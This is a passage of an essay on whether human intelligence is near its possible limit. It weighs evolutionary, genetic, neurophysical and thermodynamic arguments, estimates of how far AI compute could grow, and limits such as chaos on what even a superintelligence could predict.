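A related argument is that evolution has already made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996) holds that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man temporarily brilliant. If a little more of some brain chemical could make people much cleverer with no drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have had more of it, and the trait would have spread.

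The essayist Gwern Branwen uses this argument to explain why supplements that promise to improve thinking so often disappoint. He also looks for exceptions in the law's wording. An enhancement might be complicated or minor, or it might reduce reproduction in a way that people today don't mind.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, offers iodine and coffee as counterexamples. Iodine supplements have prevented a great deal of intellectual disability where diets contain too little iodine. But iodine is a chemical element, so no mutation could have enabled the body to make it, and the supplements mostly bring people up to a normal level. Coffee has only a modest effect. Both examples are compatible with the law as Yudkowsky worded it.

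The Algernon argument is a good reason to doubt that a pill could turn an average person into a genius. It is a much weaker reason to think the brain is near the best possible design, because it covers only changes that could easily have evolved. A mind could not have evolved to move to different hardware or to remember perfectly everything it reads.

### The least intelligent species that could start a civilisation

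Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that people are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and far from the most intelligent one possible. *How intelligent are we?*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, gives the reasoning. The brains of rat-like animals took about 50 million years to evolve into the brains of chimpanzees. Human brains took only about 5 million more and needed only minor changes in structure. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have changed our brains much since. If some less intelligent ancestor had been able to start a civilisation, it would have done so, and we would not be here in our present form. A species that finds itself in a young civilisation should therefore expect to be close to the minimum intelligence needed to start one.

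This assumes that civilisation begins soon after brains become good enough for it. But people with brains about as large as ours lived for around 200,000 years before anyone farmed. After the last ice age, farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. That timing suggests that farming had required a better climate or enough practical knowledge, not better brains. Selection could have raised human intelligence above the minimum before farming began, although 200,000 years is short compared with 5 million.

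Even if the threshold argument is right about the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation, it implies nothing about the maximum that physics allows. Technically Exists argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the two were the same, as it would be if an aircraft's slowest take-off speed were also its top speed. The two levels of intelligence seem to depend on different things, so we should not expect them to be close together.

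The coincidence argument fails if something connects the human level to the ceiling. Pressing a light switch harder doesn't make the lamp brighter, because the smallest push that works already turns it fully on. If people are universal explainers, as Deutsch thinks, minds are rather like this, and only speed and memory are left to improve, though both could still improve a great deal. For people who reject his view, the argument is a decent reason to doubt that the ceiling is just above us, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is a little higher than that or vastly higher.

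A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that brains don't seem to have become much harder to improve during human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified.

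The comparison suggests that the minimum intelligence for civilisation lies above a chimpanzee's and no higher than a human's, and that better brains were still an advantage when humans evolved. We can infer much less from it about the maximum. Yudkowsky also gives the opposing argument that, in most interesting tasks known to computer scientists, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing power, so a machine that tried to improve itself might soon stall. Ability could rise steeply between chimpanzees and people and level off soon afterwards. Brain size is also not enough by itself, because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours, and Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours.

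### Culture as the cause of human success

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that culture accounts for much of what people have achieved, whereas the chimpanzee comparison attributes nearly all of it to the brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people do well because they are very good at learning from each other, so each generation can add to what it inherits. Without the right inherited knowledge, even capable adults may be unable to feed themselves. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern, but did not prepare it as the local Yandruwandha people did. They grew weaker and died. The Yandruwandha took in a third man, John King, who survived.

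Experiments with apes support part of Henrich's account. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause and effect, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. The result is limited evidence about adult humans, because the children's brains were still developing and an adult would have done much better on all the tests.

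If Henrich is right, the chimpanzee comparison exaggerates what a better brain can achieve. A modest biological change may have made people good enough at copying one another for knowledge to start accumulating, and that knowledge may account for most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. An AI system a little more intelligent than people might not make a similar leap, because people already accumulate knowledge in libraries and universities.

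But the cultural explanation does not imply a low limit on what a mind could do. Nobody can learn more than a tiny part of what humanity knows, and people forget or garble much of what they are taught. A machine that could read nearly everything and pass on its skills exactly would be better than people at sharing knowledge, which Henrich thinks is what made them successful. His account is a reason to expect less from a small improvement in individual reasoning and more from better sharing of knowledge between minds.

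### Whether human errors show bad design

People also make predictable mistakes. In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus takes these as evidence of poor design. A kluge is a clumsy solution that works well enough, and memory is one of his main examples. A computer can store each item at a known address and fetch it exactly, but people find memories through cues and context, so they confuse similar events and may walk to where they parked the car yesterday instead of today.

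Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who study human thinking with computer models, give such mistakes a more favourable explanation. Their 2020 paper on resource-rational analysis compares people with a mind that makes the best use of limited time and computing power, rather than with a perfect reasoner. This approach can explain anchoring, the tendency of people estimating an unknown quantity to start from a number they have just heard and not move far enough away from it.

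Suppose someone's first guess is wrong by 64, each round of further thought halves the error, and the effort of each round is as bad as being wrong by 6. The first three rounds reduce the error to 32, then 16, then 8, and each is worth the effort. A fourth would reduce it by only 4, which is not. A sensible person would therefore stop after three rounds, and would look biased because their answer would still be off by 8 in the direction of their first guess.

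*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues that human experts in some fields see problems in a way that is in a sense optimal, because they have learned the smallest set of cues needed to act well. An experienced firefighter, for example, can recognise a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. Such skill depends on clear feedback, so weather forecasters and chess masters become very good, while stockbrokers and parole officers, who lack that feedback, tend to perform badly.

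Marcus and resource-rational analysts could each be right about some mistakes. Critics of the resource-rational approach can object that almost any mistake looks sensible if the analyst is free to assume how much time and effort thinking takes. To answer this, researchers have to measure that time and effort separately, or use their estimates to predict mistakes that nobody has yet looked for.

This disagreement matters less to the ceiling claim than it seems to. If Marcus is right, a better design could do more with the same resources, and even if Lieder and Griffiths are right, more resources would still help. In the example above, if thinking took a tenth of the resources, the same person would continue until the error was only 1. Human thought may make excellent use of slow neurons and a small energy supply, but a machine could have faster parts and more energy.

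### How far existing genes could take people

None of the arguments so far shows how large the shortfall is. Hsu, a physicist who also works on genetics, tries to estimate it for human beings in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He asks how intelligent a person could be if they had the best version of every relevant gene found anywhere in the human population.

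Genes account for a large part of the differences in test scores among people who grow up in good conditions. In the studies Hsu cites, the correlation in IQ is 0.77 between identical twins raised apart, but only 0.05 between unrelated children raised in the same family. He estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, that most of the rarer versions are slightly harmful, and that their effects are roughly additive.

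The arithmetic resembles counting heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is only 50, because heads and tails mostly cancel out. A run of 10,000 heads would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations. Hsu likewise concludes that a person with nearly all the favourable variants would be about 100 standard deviations above average, where one standard deviation is 15 IQ points. He puts the mathematician John von Neumann at perhaps 6 standard deviations above average.

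Hsu's own numbers suggest a lower figure. The coin-toss calculation treats good and bad variants as equally common, but Hsu thinks the harmful ones are rare. In a simplified model elsewhere in the same notes, an average person has 1,000 harmful variants and someone 3 standard deviations above average has 900. If removing 100 adds 3 standard deviations, removing all 1,000 would add about 30.

The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu compared the DNA of pairs of people and found about 40 extra genetic differences for each standard deviation of difference in ability. The total number of differences varied by about 1,500 from pair to pair. Even after averaging, he expected random variation of between 50 and 100, which is larger than the effect he found. He argues that the number of variants is unlikely to be much above 10,000, because a larger number would have made the effect easier to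 see.

Thirty standard deviations would still be far beyond anyone who has ever lived. A more serious objection is that the effects may not keep adding up. Any two rare variants seldom occur together in living people, so Hsu can mostly ignore how they interact. A person with none of the harmful variants would have a combination of genes that nobody has ever had, and adding up the effects might fail completely there, even though it works for ordinary differences.

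Applying this reasoning to height shows how badly it could fail. Hsu found similar numbers for height, which has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres among men. A man could then be about 2 metres taller than average on the lower estimate, or 7 metres taller on the higher one, making him nearly 9 metres tall. A human skeleton could not support him, because as a body grows, its weight increases faster than the strength of its bones. Brains probably have limits of their own, but we can't work out where they are from the genetic arithmetic.

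Hsu can reply that plant and animal breeders have pushed traits far outside their original range. After more than 100 generations of selection for high or low oil content, two strains of maize differ in oil content by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. But breeders can accept side effects that would be fatal in the wild. Hens that lay so many eggs are prone to broken bones, partly because the shells use up so much calcium. A mind also has many abilities that must work together, so breeding for high test scores might damage something that the tests don't measure.

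Measuring intelligence is also a problem. An IQ score ranks someone against other people, and only about one person in a billion should be 6 standard deviations above average. Nobody has worked out what a person 30 standard deviations above average could do. Environment affects the scores too. In some cases they have risen by the equivalent of 30 points in about a century, much too fast for genetic change to be the main cause.

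Even if the lower figure is three times too high, people could still be 10 standard deviations above average, well beyond von Neumann. The harmful variants persist because new mutations keep appearing and each does too little damage for selection to remove it quickly. Evolution has therefore probably not reached the best version of the human brain, let alone the best possible mind of any kind.

### Birds and aircraft

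Evolution and engineers have both solved the problem of flight. The common swift can reach about 110 kilometres an hour in level flight, and a peregrine falcon can exceed 300 in a dive. An airliner cruises at about 900, and the SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at more than 3,500. Birds have been evolving for well over 100 million years, but they could not evolve jet engines. Supersonic flight would also probably not help a swift catch more insects.

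Engineers can therefore beat evolution by a wide margin even at something evolution does well. But speed is a single quantity, and aircraft designers could increase it while giving up most of what a bird can do. An SR-71 could not land on a branch, find its own food, repair a damaged wing or produce another SR-71. If good thinking depends on a few quantities that engineers can increase in the same way, machines may surpass people as easily as jets surpass swifts. If it depends on many abilities working together, as a bird's survival does, progress could be much slower. Evolution left enormous room for improvement in flight speed but almost none in the eye's detection of faint light, and we can't tell which case the brain resembles more just from knowing that it evolved.

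## How close the brain is to the physical limits of computing

Physics offers a more direct test than evolutionary history. Engineers can measure how fast brains and computers send signals and how much energy they use, then compare the results with physical limits. The brain is extremely slow by these standards, but it does much better on energy, and some people think its efficiency is close to the best that any practical machine could achieve.

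### Brains and computers compared

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | about 100 metres a second | at least 100 million metres a second |
| Fastest switching | about 1,000 times a second | more than a billion times a second |
| Power | about 20 watts | hundreds of watts or more for one large AI chip |
| Size | about 1.4 kilograms | no fixed limit |
| Working memory | about seven items | several books |

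The figure of seven items comes from a paper by the psychologist George Miller, which *Artificial Stupidity* cites. Later researchers have put the figure closer to four.

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and the fastest of these signals travel about 10 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, most of the way across the brain. An electronic signal travels about 100 kilometres in that time. A machine as wide as a large city could therefore pass signals between its parts as quickly as the brain does, so the speed of light would allow a mind far larger than a human one.

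These figures do not show that a machine would think a million times faster. The brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once, so it needs few steps in a row. People can recognise a complicated scene in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only about ten steps. A computer with faster parts but fewer of them might take longer.

### Ten bits a second

People act on information at a still lower rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and put the rate at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so an expert typist who types about 10 characters a second produces about 10 bits a second.

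Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These solvers study the cube first and make all their moves afterwards. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder memorised its arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second. The other results range from 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

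A single eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second. One neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about 10 bits a second, the same rate as the whole person. Zheng and Meister cannot explain why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce so little output.

Part of the answer may be that these measurements leave out most of what the brain does. A measurement of typing, for example, includes the choice of keys but not the control that keeps the typist upright. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding about conscious tasks "airtight" but said the rate could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were included, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply arguing that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second. Both sides can be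 right, since one is measuring only the choices that matter to a task and the other is also measuring the control of the body.

Complex thinking can produce output at a low rate. A chess player choosing among 35 legal moves conveys only about 5 bits, even if the move is brilliant and took 20 minutes to find. The low rate matters more to people who hope to keep up with machines by connecting their brains to them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that typing through a brain implant might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may not be able to overcome the speed limit on conscious thought.

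### The least energy that computing needs

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, so the cell has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, and they do so by taking in heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is the Landauer limit:

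E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A watt is one joule per second, so the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Dividing the earlier figure of 7 × 10^21 by 10^15 gives 7 million, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the brain uses 7 million times more energy than it needs to.

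The division is a mistake, because the two numbers count different things. Carlsmith's operations are additions and multiplications, and each one can involve many erasures. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit answer discards at least 8 bits, and a real chip discards many more while computing the answer.

Carlsmith also estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the same tasks as the brain, which may differ greatly from how much computing the brain does. A person might take a minute to multiply two large numbers, with billions of neurons active throughout, while a calculator can get the same answer with very few operations. The brain also does not use all its energy for computing. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review that found the brain uses only about 5% more energy during demanding mental tasks than at rest.

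Published estimates of the brain's efficiency vary widely. *Brain activity and cognition*, a 2015 article, cites work on blowflies in which one bit of visual information required about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells. That is roughly 300,000 times the Landauer limit. The article also gives the energy in joules, but that figure is inconsistent with the first, since it works out at more than 10 million times the limit.

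At the other extreme, Ma and Guo (2026) claim in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* that the brain is 79% efficient by Landauer's standard. They simulated spherical clusters of up to 15,600 neurons and extended the results to the brain's 86 billion. They call their estimate a rough reference, and it depends on their theory that the brain stores information in long repeating patterns of activity across these clusters. Any calculation of efficiency also requires deciding what counts as a bit in the brain, which neuroscientists have not settled.

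The Landauer calculation is safer as an upper bound. If the brain works by erasing bits, it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 of them a second. Other physical limits are much higher. Genewein and colleagues list Bremermann's limit, which caps computing at about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter, though nobody knows how to build anything close to that.

### The costs of a larger brain

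Physics may not allow much better brains, even if it allows much better computers. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) explains why enlarging a brain brings smaller and smaller gains.

In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so that each can connect to more of the others. Bigger neurons are further apart, so signals need longer axons and take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%. Thicker axons also take up more space. If the bundle of axons joining the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep signals just as fast and connections just as dense, it would push the halves apart and cancel the gain.

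*Evolution of the human brain*, a 2014 review, puts the total length of the brain's connections at more than 100,000 kilometres. Communication already accounts for about 80% of the energy used in the human cortex.

Primates partly escape this problem because their neurons grow very little as their brains get larger. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing about 45 kilograms. Shrinking human neurons further would bring them closer together but make them unreliable. A neuron fires when valves called ion channels open in its membrane, and heat can open a channel by accident. This makes little difference in a large neuron, which has many channels, but in an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal.

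The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that the brain's thinnest axons produce about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer ion channels would produce fewer false signals but use more energy. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from a larger brain, not a hard limit.

This is good evidence that evolution could not easily have made people much more intelligent by enlarging their brains. It is much weaker evidence about machines, because they do not have axons or ion channels. Kelly had asked why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the trade-offs he and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel describe come mostly from biology. It points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others,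 which would be surprising if improving one ability usually damaged another.

That correlation doesn't rule out trade-offs in the best brains. Poor health or harmful mutations could lower all of someone's abilities at once, which would make abilities correlate across the population even if the best brains could improve in one respect only by getting worse in another. The argument from different materials is stronger, since a machine's wires can carry signals a million times faster than axons.

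### The case that the brain is already efficient

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that changing the materials would help less than people expect. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. Cannell thinks it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size, after accounting for the energy that reliability and wiring require.

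He argues that a bit represented with only the Landauer energy would be useless, because heat would flip it about half the time. A reliable bit needs about 50 times as much energy. He then treats a wire as a row of segments, each about a nanometre long, and each segment must use up at least the energy of one bit to pass the signal on. At about 10 bits a second for each connection, the brain's wiring would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

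Synapses, the junctions between neurons, would need a similar amount of power. Cannell compares a synapse to a device that multiplies two quantities by letting electric charge flow. To be about as precise as an 8-bit number, it must move around 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer there would be too much random noise. He assumes the whole brain has a power budget of 10 watts, so he concludes that little of it is wasted.

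Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like machine switching a billion times a second instead of a thousand would need 10 megawatts, and one the size of a brain would become hotter than the surface of the Sun. A slow machine can use its energy for a huge memory instead. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip from 2021 could do as many operations a second as the brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. It would take about 1,000 chips to hold one brain-sized network, although together they could run about 1,000 copies of it.

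If Cannell is right, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvements in ordinary hardware by the time they match the brain's efficiency. A human-level AI system could not then make itself vastly more capable overnight by redesigning its chips. He limits the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and accepts that the brain is probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

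*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, written under the pseudonym DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. Representing a bit reliably takes more energy, but a well-designed machine could recover most of that energy when erasing the bit. A synapse may need a lot of charge, but a digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using about a twenty-thousandth of the energy that Cannell's calculation requires. Thermodynamics also sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

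Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit. Reversible computers, which recover it, might never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. This is a large concession, because the claim now depends on what engineers can build, and someone might find a way to make reversible computers practical.

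Cannell also helped pay for a contest to test his argument, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results. Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, rejected the idea that a wire is a row of separate bits. On a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so no segment has to copy a bit from its neighbour.

Another winner, spxtr, gave a counterexample. A particular 100-metre coaxial cable, fed with one watt, loses about 0.9 watts as heat and could carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is less than a hundredth of the energy per bit per millimetre that Cannell had called a minimum. The cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, so the example disproves Cannell's claim of a physical minimum but doesn't show how to wire a better computer. After the contest, its organiser was much more sceptical of Cannell's model but still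 thought many of his points about design trade-offs were sensible.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objected that much of Cannell's analysis resembles Carlsmith's method of estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms, which does not measure how efficiently the brain does its work. A network could have perfectly efficient synapses and still use a thousand times more of them than the task needs. Cannell separately argues that the brain's software is efficient, based on the success of artificial neural networks that resemble the brain, but he describes this argument as softer and less quantitative.

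### Efficient brains and enormous machines

Even if Cannell is right that no machine could do more with 20 watts than a brain does, a machine with a billion watts could have as much computing capacity as 50 million brains. If it were 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, it would still have the capacity of 50,000. Genewein and colleagues mention that companies are already investing in AI infrastructure on this gigawatt scale, so a limit on efficiency doesn't usefully limit a machine's total capacity.

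Efficiency matters more for how many machines people can run. A computer as able as a person that used 1,000 times the brain's power would need 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2 an hour, which is cheap for such a worker. But a participant in the discussion *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* put the world's power supply at under 5 terawatts, and calculated that all of it could run only 250 million such machines.

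Greater capacity does not automatically produce a better mind. Hardware equivalent to 50,000 brains might run 50,000 ordinary minds, or one very large one if anyone knows how to write the software for it. Wiring limits machines too. According to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), a computer uses only about 20% of its power for computing and the rest for moving data. The split in the human cortex is almost the same. But a data centre can draw on a power station and use a river for cooling, so it isn't limited, as a brain is, by the size of a skull and the energy in food.

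### What digital minds gain

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that increase as computers improve. Some would make a single mind more capable, while others would mainly help groups of minds.

| Advantage | Effect on one mind | Effect on a group |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Takes in far more information | Members can exchange more |
| Faster processing | Thinks for longer in the same time | Each member works faster |
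| Larger memory | Considers more at once and forgets less | Members can share large records |
| Moving between machines | Gains access to better hardware | Members can go wherever there is spare capacity |
| Exact copying | Little direct effect | As many members as the hardware allows |
| Shared experience | Learns from what its copies have done | Members need not repeat each other's lessons |

The first three clearly raise the limit on what one mind can do. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, while current AI systems can take in several books in seconds. Memory could matter even more, because someone who can hold only a few ideas in mind at once may never notice a connection that involves 50 of them. People can write ideas down, but they still have to know which pages to compare.

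Moving to another machine makes a mind more intelligent only if the new machine is better. But being able to move removes a limit on every animal, which cannot leave its brain for a faster one. Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies of a model would not make any individual copy more intelligent, though the copies might form a much more capable organisation. Developers can, however, use copying to produce a better individual indirectly, by making many copies, changing each slightly and keeping the best.

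Shared experience can help one mind as well as a group. If 1,000 copies of a model each learn from different patients, developers can combine what the copies learned into a single model that has in effect treated them all. Human doctors can pass on only what they can put into words. But Genewein and colleagues warn that records of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from. A model might see which treatment a doctor chose but not what the doctor had noticed about the patient, and draw the wrong lesson.

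They also say that analogue hardware, which represents quantities by continuous signals instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy than digital hardware but would be harder to copy exactly.

### How much room remains

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to quantify the remaining room for improvement. They call the work, published through the research organisation Forethought, a rough research note. They measure progress by effective compute, which counts better software as well as better or more numerous chips.

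| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^13 times |
| Better chips of the current kind | about 200 times |
| All chip improvements up to the Landauer limit | about 10^6 times |
| More chips, with solar power collected on Earth | about 10^5 times |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | a further 10^9 times |

The chip estimate is the simplest. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Davidson and colleagues assume that each operation erases about 10 bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, so their energy efficiency could improve roughly three-million-fold, or more if reversible computers are possible.

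For production, they estimate that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow about 300,000 times more computing. Combining the gains from software, chips and Earth-based energy gives a total increase of about 10^24-fold. Collecting all the Sun's energy would raise that to about 10^33-fold.

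More than half of the Earth-based total, counted in powers of ten, comes from software, which is also the least certain part. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations. They guessed that training GPT-6, an OpenAI model that did not exist when they wrote, would take 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, people would learn 10^5 times more efficiently than the model. A further factor of 10^4 to 10^12 would come from improving on people, with better teaching material, more time spent on study, and algorithms free of the brain's biological constraints. Multiplied together, these give a software total between 10^9 and 10^17, and they use the middle of that range.

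The lifetime figure is the total from 10^15 operations a second over about 30 years, so it is only as reliable as Carlsmith's estimate of that rate, which could be 100 times too high or too low. It also leaves out everything evolution contributed before birth. A baby's brain is already good at learning about faces, objects and language, while a new AI model starts with much less. Some of the model's extra training may make up for that, in which case people are less efficient than the comparison suggests, and better software might save less computing.

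The chip and energy estimates do not have this problem, and they still allow about a 10^11-fold increase from hardware on Earth. Davidson and colleagues set aside human obstacles, such as regulation, and note that progress could slow long before reaching any physical limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it would take 24 years to grow by a factor of 10^24.

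None of these numbers is a measure of intelligence, because nobody knows how much ability each tenfold increase would add.

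## What no amount of intelligence can find out

A mind with unlimited computing power would still have to learn about the world by observing it, and there would be problems it could not solve. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits that would apply even to a superintelligence.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light |
| Real time | An experiment on an animal takes as long as the animal's body takes to respond |
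| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | No instrument measures with perfect precision |
| Complexity | Some problems have solutions that may take impossibly long to find |
| Logic | No program can answer certain questions about all other programs |

A limit is evidence that people are near the highest possible intelligence only if it would stop the best possible mind at about the point where it stops people. The speed of light is clearly not such a limit, since signals in the brain travel about three million times slower than light. The other limits are harder to judge.

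### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially. A forecast of such a system stays useful for a time of about

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow, the tolerance is the largest error we can accept, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes better measurement surprisingly unrewarding. Suppose the error in a pinball's position grows tenfold at each bounce. Then λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per bounce, and measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely lets us predict only three more bounces.

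In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, calculates how fast a small error in a ball's position would grow as the ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is at least 5 centimetres from the next. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they hit slightly different parts of its curved edge and leave at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown at least fivefold (twice the gap between the disks, divided by the radius).

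Nobody can usefully measure the ball's starting position more precisely than to about the width of an atom, because quantum mechanics would make its velocity less certain. After 12 bounces, an error that small grows to 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk, so no forecaster could tell whether the ball would hit or miss the next disk. By the same formula, someone who knew the starting position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. The best possible forecaster, with measurements a million times finer, could predict only about nine more.

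Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to the weather. They say detailed simulations of the weather more than about 10 days ahead do worse than a guess based on past weather for the place and season. Shorter forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and Heninger and Johnson suspect this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

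The 10-day figure may reflect current measurements and models more than the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The forecasts then stayed useful more than 30 days ahead. A real forecaster could not do this, because it requires knowing the later weather, and some of the gain came from cancelling the model's own errors. But the result suggests that a better forecaster might forecast much further ahead than people can now, though still not a year ahead.

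Chaos leaves many general facts predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict averages like these better than people can, and find patterns people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also change unpredictably.

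They also think that chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much the whole brain magnifies tiny disturbances into different actions. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strongest version of the claim false, since some human behaviour can be predicted long in advance. Manipulation may not need much detailed prediction anyway, as when a swindler writes to 10,000 people without needing to know which of them will reply.

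Heninger and Johnson add that chaos could make a human brain much harder to simulate, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron would soon become inaccurate. That would be an obstacle to predicting exactly what a particular person will think next week, but less of an obstacle to building a machine that thinks as well as a person, since the machine's thoughts do not have to match anyone's.

### Steering without predicting

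Heninger concluded that people who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. When *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, commenters accepted the mathematics but rejected this conclusion. Heninger's own description of professional players supports their objection. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. According to one commenter, the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

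Even in the chaotic part, steering the ball takes much less foresight than predicting its whole path. Suppose a device can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error grows to only half a millimetre by the next disk, where the device corrects it. The device could guide the ball through thousands of bounces, although it could predict only about three. But if it corrected the ball only once every four bounces, the error would grow to more than 6 centimetres between corrections, and the device could no longer bring the ball back on course.

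Engineers already control unstable systems in this way. In a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor, the plasma would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems did not keep correcting it. Those systems are not very intelligent. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that fast correction, good prediction and strong intervention can each partly replace the others. Sensitivity to small disturbances can even help, because a small push at the right moment may have a large effect.

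This reply works only where someone can keep observing the system and acting on it. Nobody can nudge the atmosphere in enough places to choose next month's weather, and a rival acting on the same system may undo every nudge. But people often have other ways to get what they want. A pinball player who cared only about the score could reprogram the machine. The same commenter pointed out that a government worried about hurricanes could change its tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that fewer people built houses on the coast.

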